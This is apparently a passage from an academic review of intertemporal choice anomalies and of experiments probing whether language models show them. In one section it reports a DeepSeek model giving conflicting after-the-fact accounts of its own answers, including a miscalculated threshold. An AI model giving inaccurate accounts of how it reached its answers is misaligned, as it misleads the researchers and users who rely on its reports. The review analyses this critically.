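The preference for improving sequences also depends on the time between events. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and one with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90 percent scheduled the aunt first, and 83 percent did when the first of the two weekends was 26 weeks away. When one visit was this weekend and the other 26 weeks later, only 52 percent scheduled the aunt first.

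Loewenstein and Prelec treat the 26-week answers as a reversal, although a bare majority still put the aunt first. The counts do show that some individuals reversed. Twenty-three visitors put the friends first when the visits were 26 weeks apart, and at most 13 of them can also have put the friends first for either pair of visits a week apart. The other 10 or more put the aunt first for both of those pairs but the friends first across the 26-week gap, a pattern that no single discount rate produces.

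Some of this may have little to do with sequences. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that people might want to get the aunt's visit over with even if it were the only event to schedule. The French dinner is better evidence, because the students were also asked about that dinner on its own, and most gave the opposite answer.

People also like to spread good things out. In another of the 1993 studies, 52 museum visitors used a scale of 1 to 10 to rate 30 orderings of the same five weekends. Two of the weekends were boring, two were moderately enjoyable and one was very enjoyable. The order that improved steadily averaged 6.1, and its reverse averaged 3.3. The highest-rated order, at 7.3, alternated moderately enjoyable and boring weekends before ending with the very enjoyable one.

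Loewenstein and Prelec's model has a term for each motive:

Value = Σu_t + βΣd_t + σΣ|d_t|

Here u_t is the utility of period t. The deviation d_t is what the person would have received by period t if the total were spread evenly, minus what they actually received. A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means they like an even spread. If utility is proportional to money, the deviations for the rising wage are $2,000, $3,000, $3,000, $2,000 and zero, which add up to $10,000. For the falling wage they add up to −$10,000, and for a flat $25,000 a year they are all zero.

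The σ term is the same for the rising and falling wages, so an experiment that offers no flat option reveals only the sign of β. A person prefers rising to flat only if β + σ is above zero, meaning that the liking for improvement outweighs the liking for evenness. In the weekend study, β was positive for 77 percent of people and σ was negative for 67 percent. Only 42 percent had both signs and a β large enough for them to prefer rising to flat.

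### Tasks in which the effect disappears

Most of the early studies asked people to choose between ready-made sequences or rate them. When Frederick and Loewenstein used other tasks, the preference for improvement mostly disappeared.

Frederick and Loewenstein first let people build their own series. In one version, 90 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spread 20 headaches, 20 massages and 20 sushi dinners over five years. For headaches, 56 percent made an improving series, with more of them early on. Only 12 percent did so for massages and 8 percent for sushi, and most people spread both evenly or nearly evenly. The effect therefore depends on what is being scheduled, and dread of bad events seems stronger than the pleasure of anticipating good ones. Frederick and Loewenstein also cite work by Gretchen Chapman that found a preference for improving sequences of health outcomes,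 but that result came from a choice task.

The effect weakened further when people had to put a price on a series. The researchers told 181 Princeton students that one laboratory would pay $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year, while another would pay $1,000 now and an amount in a year that the students had to fill in. Anyone willing to give up money for an improving series would write less than $2,000, and only four students did. The average answer was $2,711, so students wanted an extra $1,711 next year to make up for getting $1,000 less now, which is ordinary discounting at a rather steep rate of 71 percent.

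The change of task also affected choices about dinners. Fifty-one percent of people put the better restaurant second when asked which order they preferred, but only 37 percent did when asked which they would pay more for. Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that people looking at a list of rising and falling numbers notice little except the direction, and that improvement sounds better than decline. A question about price makes them think about what they give up by waiting.

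### Explanations

One reason to prefer an improving sequence is that saving the best for last gives a person longer to look forward to it, and facing the worst first shortens the dread. But people can also look forward to a single French dinner, which most of the students wanted sooner, so anticipation can't be the whole explanation.

Adaptation and loss aversion apply only to a series. If people get used to each wage and judge the next one against it, a rising series feels like four gains and a falling one like four losses, and losses hurt more than gains please. People may be wrong about how a series will feel. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a study by Novemsky and Ratner in which people eating two jellybeans in a row expected the first to affect their enjoyment of the second, but it did not.

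Self-control is a motive specific to money, so it doesn't explain the choices about dinners. The savings argument assumes that the worker will put aside $6,000 in the first two years and leave it alone. Someone who expects to spend it may prefer an employer who pays it later. The argument may have persuaded so few people because they accepted the arithmetic but doubted their own discipline.

People may also assume that the series will continue. If a wage has risen to $27,000, they may expect $28,000 next year, and if it has dropped to $23,000, they may expect $22,000. Frederick and Loewenstein note that people may do this even when the experimenter tells them not to.

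A newer account comes from Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, which proposes that people and other agents seek outcomes that turn out better than they expected. The quantity they maximise is the expected sum of future prediction errors, discounted for delay, and it simplifies to

U = V − V̂

where V is the discounted value the agent will actually receive and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. Gershman argues that before an agent reaches its goal, prediction errors roughly track the rate at which estimated value rises, so an agent that seeks them will prefer increasing rewards.

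Whether this works for wages depends on what the person expects. If they expect every year to pay the same as the first, then at 5 percent interest the rising wage is worth about $8,650 more than expected and the falling wage about $8,650 less, so they choose the rising one. If V̂ is the same for both jobs, U is higher for the falling wage, because its V is higher. If the person values both series correctly, U is zero for both. Respondents see all five wages before they choose, so it isn't clear where the surprise would come from, unless they imagine themselves adapting to each wage as it arrives.

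An explanation of the other anomalies does not necessarily explain the preference for improving sequences. Wang's attention model, for example, predicts a preference for declining sequences whenever the baseline discount factor shrinks with delay. With the numbers used earlier for the hidden-zero effect, the model assigns a value of 129 to $140 now and $100 in a year, but only 119 to $100 now and $140 in a year.

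### The peak-end rule

The improving-sequence effect is about what people choose beforehand, but it is easy to confuse with the peak-end rule, which is about memory. As *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) explains, people looking back on an experience give most weight to its most intense and final moments, and neglect how long it lasted.

The peak-end rule and a preference for improvement both favour a series that ends with its best part, so an experiment needs cases where their predictions differ. Four days with enjoyment ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 9 have the same peak and ending as days rated 5, 3, 1 and 9. The peak-end rule predicts equally good memories of both, while someone who likes steady improvement should choose the first series. The two are linked if people plan with their future memories in mind. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a baseball fan who hopes the star pitcher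 will play in the second of two games because the second will dominate the memory of the day.

### A test for language models

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model for the improving-sequence effect. Preprint searches for "wage profile", "sequence preference" and "increasing payments" turn up no direct test.

The closest evidence, on prediction errors, comes from *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026). It reports that models, like people, gave higher happiness ratings after gains than after losses, and that the ratings of more advanced OpenAI models depended more on earlier outcomes. A model must take earlier outcomes into account to treat a rise as a gain, but the models rated outcomes that had already happened, so the ratings don't show which sequence a model would choose in advance.

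An experimenter can easily test for this preference directly by offering a choice of $125,000 over five years in rising, flat or falling payments. The experimenter can then offer the same choice with experiences, such as 20 massages that go from two a year to six, stay at four, or go from six to two. Using identical massages keeps the totals equal, whereas the totals for a mixture of good and boring weekends would depend on how much better the good ones are.

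The table gives the answers to expect from a model that computes present value at 5 percent and from one that reproduces typical human answers.

| Question | Present-value answer | Human-like answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which wage series is best? | falling, then flat, then rising | rising |
| How much more per year must the rising wage pay to match the falling one? | $195 | nothing |
| What sum in a year, with $1,000 now, matches $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year? | $2,050 | about $2,700 |
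| How should the massages be arranged? | no market rate applies; most first if it discounts them | equal numbers each year |
| Which dinner should come first? | no market rate applies; French if it discounts dinners | a near-even split |

The second and third questions are the most informative because they require numerical answers. A model could choose the falling wage because its training data included the claim that money now is better than money later, but it would be unlikely to arrive at $195 without calculating. A model that imitates people closely should also share their inconsistency, taking the rising wage in a direct choice and then giving a figure well over $2,050 in the matching question.

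Each question should come in two versions, one in which the model chooses for itself and one in which it advises a user, as in *EconEvals*. A model that computes present value should prefer the falling wage in both, perhaps with a suggestion to save the difference. For a model that follows human text, the advice version is harder to predict, because people writing about investment favour early money, while people writing about careers favour steady raises.

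The prompt should specify that the job ends after five years, that prices will stay the same and that the final wage won't affect later pay. Otherwise the rising wage could be the better choice for ordinary financial reasons. Half the prompts should also include the 5 percent interest rate, to separate models that can't do the calculation from those that can but don't without a cue. The experimenter should use all six orders of the three options.

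Testers should avoid the published wages and restaurants, since a model may recognise them. In the exchange about 20 cents in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, the model explained its switch by describing how humans value rewards, and named hyperbolic discounting. A new pair of treats would work as well as French and Greek dinners. Testers should first ask the model, in a separate prompt, when it would prefer to have the better treat if that were the only one. If it chooses the earlier date in that case, but the later date when the lesser treat takes the other, it has reproduced the Harvard students' reversal.

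## Which of the four effects show incoherent preferences

All four effects conflict with discounted utility, but this does not by itself show that a person or model has incoherent preferences. Preferences are coherent, in the sense used here, if they form a single ranking of options, with no cycles and one place for each option. An option is a sum and a time, such as $110 on 1 June 2027, or a series of these. Discounted utility requires much more, including a single constant discount rate and the independence of periods, and a chooser can break these extra rules and still have a single ranking.

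### One rule behind the magnitude and sign effects

A single rule can produce both effects, as in the earlier example of a person who minded any wait as much as losing $30. Take an agent with the same 5 percent discount rate but a cost of $10 for any outcome still pending. The value of a sum x after t years is then

V(x, t) = x/1.05^t − 10 if t is above zero, and V(x, 0) = x

where x is negative for a payment. To give up $15 now, the agent needs a sum y in a year such that y/1.05 − 10 = 15, which is $26.25. To put off a payment of $3,000, it would accept a later payment y only if y/1.05 + 10 is at most 3,000, so its limit is $3,139.50.

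| Sum now | Least it would accept in a year instead | Implied rate | Most it would pay in a year instead | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $26.25 | 75% | $5.25 | −65% |
| $3,000 | $3,160.50 | 5.35% | $3,139.50 | 4.65% |

The four rates all differ, but the agent uses one formula that gives each combination of sum and date a single value, so its choices on a given day can't contradict each other. The magnitude and sign effects that *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports are therefore not evidence of incoherence by themselves.

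The fixed cost comes from Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2009), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*. They asked 27 students to match payments today with payments of up to $100 in three days to six months, and paid out on one randomly drawn answer per session. In their formula, a delayed dollar keeps the fraction

D(y, t) = e^(−rt) − b/y

of its value, where y is the delayed sum, r is the discount rate and b is the fixed cost. The cost averaged about $4. Once the formula included it, the data gave little support to the proportional present bias of the beta-delta model. A proportional bias can't produce a magnitude effect anyway, because it takes the same share of every sum.

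Benhabib and colleagues tested only gains. If their formula is applied to losses, postponing a payment is worth $4, so the formula predicts the same magnitude effect for losses as for gains, and no sign effect. Hardisty, Appelt and Weber (2013), in *Good or Bad, We Want it Now*, proposed the version used in the example, in which people want both gains and losses settled immediately. In three studies, they found, as this version predicted, that people discount large gains less than small ones but large losses more than small ones.

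A single fixed cost still doesn't fit people's answers very well. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* (Hardisty, 2011) reports an experiment with 199 people in which the average person equated receiving $10 now with $16.60 in a year, and $10,000 now with $13,310. These answers fit a discount rate of 33 percent and a fixed cost of about $2.50. The same rule implies that people would pay up to about $13,300 in a year to put off a $10,000 bill, but their actual limit was $10,740. A few dollars of dread can't explain that gap. Explaining the sign effect for large sums requires a lower discount rate for losses than for gains. That would depart further from discounted utility, but it would be coherent, because whether the money is received or paid is part of the option.

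A more serious problem is that the fixed cost depended on the type of question. It was about $4 when the students named a future sum to match a payment today, but about $2 when they named a sum today to match a future payment. Seven students gave the highest permitted answer to all 30 questions of the first type, which makes the $4 figure less reliable. If the difference is real, the students had no single fixed cost.

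The example also shows only that a single rule could produce the effects, and a real chooser may not follow one. *The Unified Tradeoff Model*, a paper on attribute-based models (2023), describes mounting evidence that people compare options feature by feature instead of valuing each option separately. Such comparisons can produce circular preferences. Suppose someone picks the larger sum when two options are less than six months apart, but otherwise waits only for at least 25 percent more. They prefer $110 in five months to $100 today, $120 in ten months to $110 in five, and $100 today to $120 in ten months. Offering a model sets of three options like these would test its coherence more directly than comparing its discount rates.

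Some violations of discounted utility can be profitable. Namboodiri and colleagues simulated an agent that chose whichever option gave it the highest total reward per unit of time so far. In one environment, it earned more than ten times as much as exponential and hyperbolic discounters. It would prefer a one-cent loss after a short delay to a ten-cent gain after a longer one, which looks absurd as a single choice but makes sense in a series, because the shorter delay gave it an earlier chance at a $5 reward.

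### Improving sequences, saving and borrowing

Someone who prefers an improving sequence breaks a different rule, that there is no complementarity between periods. Koopmans (1960) assumed this in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, need only a simple form of the assumption. If two plans differ only in the first two periods, the choice between them must not depend on what follows.

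A worker who dislikes pay cuts will violate it. Suppose the worker discounts at 5 percent, and each dollar of a cut hurts as much as losing another 50 cents that year. The table gives the value of two orders of pay, each followed by the same third-year wage.

| Third-year wage | $23,000, then $25,000 | $25,000, then $23,000 | Preferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23,000 | $66,764 | $66,814 | larger wage first |
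| $25,000 | $69,485 | $68,628 | smaller wage first |

With $23,000 in the third year, both orders contain a cut, so the worker takes the larger wage first. With $25,000, only one order contains a cut, and the worker avoids it. The utility of each year depends on the year before, but every complete series still has one value. The worker would also choose a five-year wage that rises from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that falls from $27,000 to $23,000, although the rising wage's present value is $886 lower.

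A liking for improvement is a good defence of choices about dinners or massages, which people can't save for later. It works less well for money, because a worker who can save and borrow freely at the market rate can always afford more with the series of payments that has the higher present value. A worker who wants to spend more later can save some of that pay, so they have no reason to prefer being paid later unless they care about the pay itself, for example because a pay cut feels like a demotion.

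The usual reply is that saving takes self-control, and $886, or about $177 a year, may be a fair price for not having to resist spending the money. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the worker would later depart from the savings plan.

Borrowing weakens the fixed-cost defence much less, because the market rate can replace the agent's discount rate but borrowing doesn't remove the bother of waiting. Suppose the agent with the $10 cost can borrow at 4 percent, and the loan, as one more pending matter, adds another $10 cost. The agent can take the later payment and borrow $3,000 now, which lowers the sum it needs in a year from $3,160.50 to $3,141. For $15, the loan would add more cost than it saves, so the agent still needs $26.25.

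Benhabib and colleagues saw something similar when they offered 10 percent interest for waiting a week to 38 people who had just earned money in other experiments. Twenty-one took all their money immediately, 16 postponed all of it and one split it. Although 10 percent a week compounds to more than 14,000 percent a year, the interest came to no more than about $5 per person, so a fixed cost of $4 for waiting would justify most of the refusals.

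### Two values for one option

No such rule can make the date/delay effect coherent. On 1 December 2026, "$110 in 6 months" and "$110 on 1 June 2027" are the same option, so any function of amounts and times gives them the same value, V(110, 182 days). Choosing $100 today over the first requires that value to be at most the value of $100 today, and choosing the second over $100 today requires it to be at least that much. Both can hold only if the two values are exactly equal, and ties can't explain a shift in one direction across many pairs.

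The function can reproduce the effect only if it takes the question's wording as a third input. A chooser with such a function violates description invariance, which requires an option to have the same value however the question describes it.

Someone who discounts at 40 percent for delays and 25 percent for dates can lose money as a result. They value the $110 at $92.97 when it is due "in 6 months" and at $98.39 when it is due "on 1 June 2027". A trader could buy the claim from them for $94 by mentioning only the delay, then sell it back for $98 by mentioning only the date, leaving them with the same claim and $4 less. The agent with the fixed cost can't be exploited this way, because it values the claim the same under either description.

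The best defence is that the two wordings convey different information. A date may sound like a firm commitment, while "in 6 months" may sound like one that might not be kept. Even a small doubt can change the choice. At a discount rate of 15 percent, $110 in six months is worth $102.58 if payment is certain, but only $97.45 if there is a 5 percent chance that it never comes. A chooser with that doubt about only the delay version would take the $100 in that version and wait for the $110 in the date version, and these preferences would be coherent.

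The human evidence doesn't fit this defence well. If a date signalled reliability, stating it alongside the delay should have made people more patient, but it made almost no difference. The result fits better with the explanation that people don't work out how long the wait is when they see only a date. That could also excuse the inconsistency, since someone who misjudges the wait may have coherent preferences and a mistaken belief. This excuse is less convincing for a model that gives the correct interval when asked.

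An experimenter can test the first defence by stating in both versions that payment is guaranteed on the exact day, and by asking in a separate prompt how likely the payment is to arrive. If the model treats both payments as certain and dates both correctly, but still chooses differently in the two versions, neither defence explains the difference.

### Time inconsistency

A chooser can also have coherent preferences today and different ones next year. The usual test, postponing both payments by the same length of time, strictly speaking tests stationarity. In Koopmans's model, stationarity means that a preference between two plans stays the same if both are delayed by one period and the same outcome fills the added period in both.

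Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties:

- Stationarity: today's choice between two payments stays the same if both move equally far into the future.
- Time invariance: the chooser treats "now or in a week" the same way whenever the question comes up.
- Time consistency: the choice between two payments on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. To test them separately, Halevy had students choose between a fixed sum, either $10 or $100, and a varying sum paid a week later. They chose once for payments starting that day, once for payments starting four weeks later (five in a second experiment), and again when those weeks had passed. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those were stationary. About half of the time-inconsistent students were stationary,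 so their preferences must have changed between the two sessions, perhaps because some were short of cash.

Breaking stationarity can be sensible. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes wine occasionally, had none yesterday and will have some in nine days. They want wine today but not in ten days, and they will still agree with that plan on the tenth day. What they want on a given day depends on what they have on the days around it, as in the preference for improving sequences.

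Whether the fixed-cost agent is time consistent depends on when it pays the cost. The table compares a single $10 charge with a $10 charge at the start of each year of waiting.

| Cost of waiting | $15 today | $20 in 1 year | $15 in 1 year | $20 in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 once | 15.00 | 9.05 | 4.29 | 8.14 |
| $10 every year | 15.00 | 9.05 | 4.29 | −1.38 |

With the single charge, the agent takes $15 today but prefers the $20 when both payments are delayed by another year. If it keeps the same rule, it will prefer the $15 again once that year has passed. A trader could charge it a fee to swap the $15 for the $20, and another fee a year later to swap back, unless the agent anticipated this.

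With the yearly charge, the agent never reverses, and its one-year rates are the same as before. It also obeys discounted utility, if being done with a matter counts as part of the outcome. It chooses as if it discounted at 5 percent and got $210 worth of relief whenever it received or paid the money: (15 + 210) × 1.05 = 26.25 + 210. So an agent can show both the magnitude effect and the sign effect without violating discounted utility. People seem to be closer to the single charge. Benhabib and colleagues also fitted a formula that covers both versions, and their estimates came out near the single charge.

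Stationarity and time consistency are harder to separate in a language model than in a person. "$100 now or $120 in a year" is the same text next year as it is today. If the prompt contains no date and the model has not changed, its answers will be the same apart from random variation, so time invariance holds. By Halevy's result, a model that breaks stationarity under these conditions is also time inconsistent. Stating a date, adding a memory of past conversations or replacing the model with a newer version can break time invariance. If that happens, an experimenter has to test time consistency directly, by fixing the payment dates and moving the stated date towards them.

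### An agent that consumes nothing

According to the market-interest argument, a chooser should take the option with the highest present value and then save or borrow. This assumes that the chooser will eventually want to spend the money. A language model has nothing to spend it on, so what the argument implies for a model depends on what the money is for.

If the model has a use for money at some later date, such as funding a project, the argument applies more strictly than it does to people. Only the final total matters, so the model should discount small and large sums, gains and losses, and rising and falling payments at the rate at which it can invest. It has no reason to spend early and no savings to protect from temptation. *Explaining the Fixed Cost Component of Discounting* emphasises students' liquidity constraints, which don't apply to a model because it has no rent to pay before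 the money arrives.

If the model has no use for money, the argument gives it no reason to prefer either option. A magnitude effect would then cost it nothing, and calling the effect a mistake would make little sense. (Whether its answers express preferences at all is a separate question.)

When a model chooses for a user, the reasons that can justify these effects in people also apply. A user who owes money on a credit card at 25 percent should take $100 now over $120 in a year, while one whose savings earn 4 percent should normally wait. A user's dread of unpaid bills or difficulty saving is also a good reason to choose an option with a lower present value, but only if the model knows about it. Prompts should therefore state whose money it is and what it is for.

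None of this affects the date/delay effect, which is still the strongest evidence of incoherent preferences. A preference for improving payments is the next strongest, because free saving and borrowing would remove most of the reasons for it. The magnitude and sign effects are the weakest evidence.

| Effect | What it violates | What could excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Date/delay | description invariance | the wordings convey different information, or the chooser misjudges the date |
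| Improving sequence | independence between periods and, for money, the rule of taking the higher present value | utility that depends on neighbouring periods; for money, the cost of self-control |
| Sign | equal discounting of gains and losses | a cost for anything pending, or a separate rate for losses |
| Magnitude | equal discounting of small and large sums | a fixed cost of waiting, or the way the value of money grows with the sum |

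## Imitation of human text or preferences of the model

A magnitude or sign effect in a language model may reflect the human text the model learned from, belong to a coherent set of preferences, or both. People pick up many of their preferences from other people, and a model could likewise learn a pattern from text and then apply it consistently, so where a pattern came from and how stable it is are separate questions.

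### Five explanations

A model could arrive at its answer to "$100 today or $120 in a year" in at least five ways:

- Recall of published experiments: the model recognises the question from a paper or textbook and gives the answer that people gave.
- Word associations: some words make "later" a more likely answer because they often occur near words about the future. This requires no knowledge of discounting research.
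- Simulation of a typical respondent: the model answers as an ordinary person would, much as it writes dialogue for a character. Unlike recall, this also works for questions that nobody has studied.
- Calculation by a financial rule: the model works out the return for waiting and compares it with a threshold, such as the market interest rate.
- A stable valuation: the model gives each dated payment one value, which predicts its answers across wordings and tasks, wherever that value came from.

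The table shows whether each explanation predicts the four effects.

| Explanation | Magnitude effect | Sign effect | Date/delay effect | Improving-sequence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | yes | yes | yes, if the model knows the studies | yes, if the model knows the studies |
| Word associations | yes, if large sums occur near words about the future | depends on words such as "pay" and "debt" | could go either way | yes, if "rising" sounds better than "falling" |
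| Simulation | yes | yes | yes | yes for choices, mostly no for prices |
| Financial rule | no | no | no, if the model dates the payment correctly | no, it favours falling payments |
| Stable valuation | possible | possible | no, if the model dates the payment correctly | possible |

The magnitude and sign effects do little to separate these explanations, because they count only against the financial rule. A date/delay effect would also count against a stable valuation, and a preference for falling wages would favour the financial rule over recall and simulation. Nobody appears to have tested a model for either effect. A model may combine explanations, for example by calculating when the numbers are easy and answering like a typical person when they are not.

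### "It shows the effect, so it imitates people"

The argument for imitation has three premises: people show the effect, the model shows it too, and the model could have got it only from people. The framing preprint supports the second premise for the magnitude and sign effects. The third is weak, since an agent with a fixed cost of waiting shows both effects without imitating anyone. *Why wait?* makes a similar point about discount rates. Slow growth in rewards leads to the same choices as fast discounting, so one cannot tell from the choices alone which of the two produced them.

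Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, asked whether a model needs human text to predict human choices. They trained a small model, with about 10 million parameters, only on a million arithmetic equations. A typical equation was 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2, which has the same form as a present-value calculation for two payments. They then gave the model the present-value calculations for choices that people had faced in earlier experiments, and recorded its internal representations of them. They fitted a regression that used these representations to predict how often people chose each option.

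The table gives the percentage of the variation in human choices that each method explained in two datasets, one of 221 people and the other of 12,906.

| Source of the predictions | 221 people | 12,906 people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, realistic amounts | 67.8 | 95.5 |
| Arithmetic model, evenly spread amounts | 64.0 | 96.1 |
| Arithmetic model, realistic amounts but corrupted answers | 60.7 | 80.1 |
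| The same network before training | 10.8 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, internal representations of the question | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Hyperbolic curve fitted to people | 53.4 | 36.1 |

Training on arithmetic made the network's representations much better at predicting people's choices, and better than a hyperbolic discount curve. So a model can acquire such representations without reading anything people wrote.

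However, the arithmetic model never made any choices itself. The regression learned from human choices how to turn the model's representations into predictions, and the researchers had already set the discount factor at 0.85 a year. This matters because a model can predict people's choices well without choosing as they do. The representations of Llama 3, a general-purpose model from Meta, predicted people's choices about as well as the arithmetic model's did, but Llama 3's own choices had almost nothing in common with people's.

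Some human behaviour also entered the training data, because the realistic amounts followed the pattern of payments from British bank accounts. The version with evenly spread amounts predicted choices about equally well, so the predictions did not depend on the human pattern. But the realistic version had the representations that most resembled human discounting, with distant times closer together than near ones.

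Zhu and colleagues did not test the four effects separately, but their fitted curves suggest a very small sign effect and no magnitude effect. The model's representations of money roughly followed x^0.42 for gains and 1.4 × x^0.45 for losses. With a discount factor of 0.85, someone who valued money this way would want 47 percent more to wait a year for a gain, and would pay up to 43 percent more to postpone a loss by a year. As with any power function, these percentages would be the same for all amounts. The study weakens the premise that human-like patterns must come from human text, but it does not explain where a model's magnitude effect comes from.

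### "It lacks the effect, so its preferences are coherent"

The opposite argument assumes that a missing effect means equal discount rates, and that equal rates mean coherent preferences.

The first assumption fails for any model whose answers do not depend on the feature under test. GPT-3.5's lexicographic preference for earlier rewards ignores the sums, so it cannot produce a magnitude effect. Qwen3-4B almost always waited for $100,000 or more, so it could hardly become more patient with larger amounts. In the experiments by Tak and colleagues, most models responded to delays and premiums so irregularly that noise could have hidden a real difference between small and large sums.

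Training in financial advice is a less obvious cause. A model that has learned to compare returns with interest rates may discount $100 and $10,000 at the same rate because it recognises a finance problem. The same model might still show a magnitude effect for massages or days off, where no interest rate applies. Its equal discount rates for money would then be real, but they would be weak evidence about its other choices.

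The second assumption fails because equal discount rates remove only one kind of inconsistency. A model with no magnitude effect could still show a date/delay effect.

A missing magnitude effect is good evidence of equal discount rates only if the model switches to the later payment at the same percentage return for small and large sums. Even then, the researcher has to vary the wording separately.

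### The missing decimal effect

*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* argues against memorisation on the grounds that the models, unlike people, showed no decimal effect and discounted exponentially. This assumes that a model that reproduces some findings would reproduce all of them. But the decimal effect is far less famous than the magnitude effect, so a model could have learned only the magnitude effect. It could also have learned about the decimal effect without applying it to a question about $25.12.

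Exponential discounting is better evidence against imitation, because hyperbolic discounting is probably the field's best-known finding, and a model that reproduced the literature would likely show it too. But GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbola in *Utility Engineering*, so this argument may hold for only some models.

Models do not always imitate well-known findings either. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models act as participants in 12 classic studies from psychology and related fields. It used studies whose effects other researchers had replicated, and these studies were very likely in the models' training data. Even so, the models' agreement with the human findings was limited and inconsistent. If a model does not show an effect, that is therefore weak evidence that it has not learned about the effect.

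Researchers can test more directly whether a model recognises an experiment. *CogGym* (2026) gave models the materials from 175 experiments, without the human results, and asked for the paper's title, authors and year and any formal model the paper used. A researcher could run this check on each discounting question and see whether the magnitude effect is larger for the questions the model recognises. A larger effect on those questions would suggest recall, although a model can also learn from a paper without being able to name it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that such checks are rare, citing a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

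Ruling out recall would still leave the other explanations. Word associations could produce a magnitude effect without a decimal effect, as the preprint proposes, and so could a rough simulation of human behaviour.

### Models that describe their own answers

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* contains what looks like direct evidence of simulation. Each of eight questions offered its 12 models a choice between an earlier payment and 20 cents three weeks later. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last, and the models had to name the first question at which they would wait.

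The researchers also added instructions, such as to be future-oriented, to act as an AI agent, or to forget being an AI and answer as a human. They calculated discount factors from the answers. These could range from 0.62 for the least patient answer to 0.95 for the most patient, so the gap between the future-oriented and present-oriented prompts could be at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that gap. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented, while Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial.

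The study reports a comparison between the models and a sample of people, but its text does not give the sample's size or average discount factor. Readers therefore cannot tell from the text how closely any model matched people on this task.

A large shift shows that a model can follow an instruction about patience, not what it would choose without one. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also gave patient answers when told to act as an AI agent, and the researchers conclude that these models regard themselves as future-oriented. But an AI agent is also a character, and the models' training data includes plenty of fiction and commentary about how such characters behave.

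After collecting the answers, the researchers asked the models to explain them. A DeepSeek model had switched at question 7, where the earlier payment was 14 cents. It first wrote that it would prefer to wait for the larger amount. When asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences and had "simulated what a likely human response would be", and it mentioned David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting. When the researchers gave it the task again, it switched at question 5 and then said that both answers were common among people.

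This is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. Its two explanations conflict, and it wrote both after answering. It also wrote that it had used a typical threshold of about 30 percent, from 14 cents to 20, but that increase is 43 percent. (Thirty percent is the decrease from 20 to 14.) Developers commonly train models to deny having preferences, so this model would probably have produced the denial whatever the cause of its answer.

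The exchange shows that the model recognised the task and could describe typical human behaviour, which both recall and simulation require. The model's shift from question 7 to question 5 is also some evidence against a stable valuation.

The switching points are evidence about the financial rule. Waiting three weeks to turn 19 cents into 20 earns about 140 percent a year, so anyone who compares returns with an ordinary interest rate should switch at question 2. A Grok model did, and its explanation included a discount-rate calculation. The other models switched between questions 3 and 7. Gemini chose question 6 and called a 33 percent return over three weeks a reasonable benchmark, although that compounds to more than 14,000 percent a year. Evidently a model can state a return without using it as an investor would. The tiny amounts make the switching points harder to interpret, since even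 a slight inconvenience from waiting would outweigh a cent or two.

### An early result on consistent choices

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the first evidence for stable preferences. The researchers told GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between money today and money in a month. The model did this 25 times at different prices, and the researchers repeated the set 100 times.

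The score measures how closely a single utility function can explain all 25 decisions in a set. A score of 1 means the decisions contain no contradictions, and 0.95 means the contradictions disappear if we allow for 5 percent of the budget being wasted. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997, compared with 0.985 for people who did the same task.

| Version of the time task | GPT-3.5's average score | Correlation between relative price and relative amount |
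|---|---|---|
| "1 point = X units" | 0.997 | −0.97 |
| "Y points = 1 unit" | 0.884 | −0.12 |
| Choice from 11 options | 0.908 | −0.50 |

The second version offers the same budgets as the first, but the model almost stopped responding to prices. People's scores also fell when the wording or format changed, though by less. So GPT-3.5 had high within-frame consistency, meaning that its answers to one wording fitted a single rule. But a stable valuation also needs across-frame consistency, which was low because the model's answers changed with the wording.

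The high score in the first version does not show that the model weighed today against next month. If it had always spent 50 points on each date, it would still have scored a perfect 1, and its purchases would have responded perfectly to prices. The estimated preferences suggest that it did somewhat more than this, shifting points towards the date when money was cheaper.

Chen and colleagues suggest that word frequencies might explain the low scores. Phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in text about dividing things, so the model may default to an even split when the format is unfamiliar. But a model that split the budget evenly every time would have kept its perfect score. The explanation works only if the model used such rules irregularly, for example by splitting evenly at some prices and not at others.

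Differences between studies also cast doubt on whether GPT-3.5 had a single valuation. In the first version of the budget task, it gave nearly equal weight to the two dates, which implies a discount rate of about 21 percent a year. Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 usually took the sooner payment and that its choices did not respond to interest rates of up to 200 percent. No single discount rate fits both results, although the prompts and payments also differed.

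GPT-3.5 is an old model, and these scores can't be used to judge current ones. The method is still useful, as long as researchers repeat it with several wordings.

### How easily measured patience shifts

Cook and colleagues found similar sensitivity in newer open-weight models. They also described their job-search problem as the sale of a good and as the sale of an asset that pays dividends. The mathematics was the same in each version, so a stable δ should not have changed.

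| Model | δ when selling an asset | δ when looking for a job |
|---|---|---|
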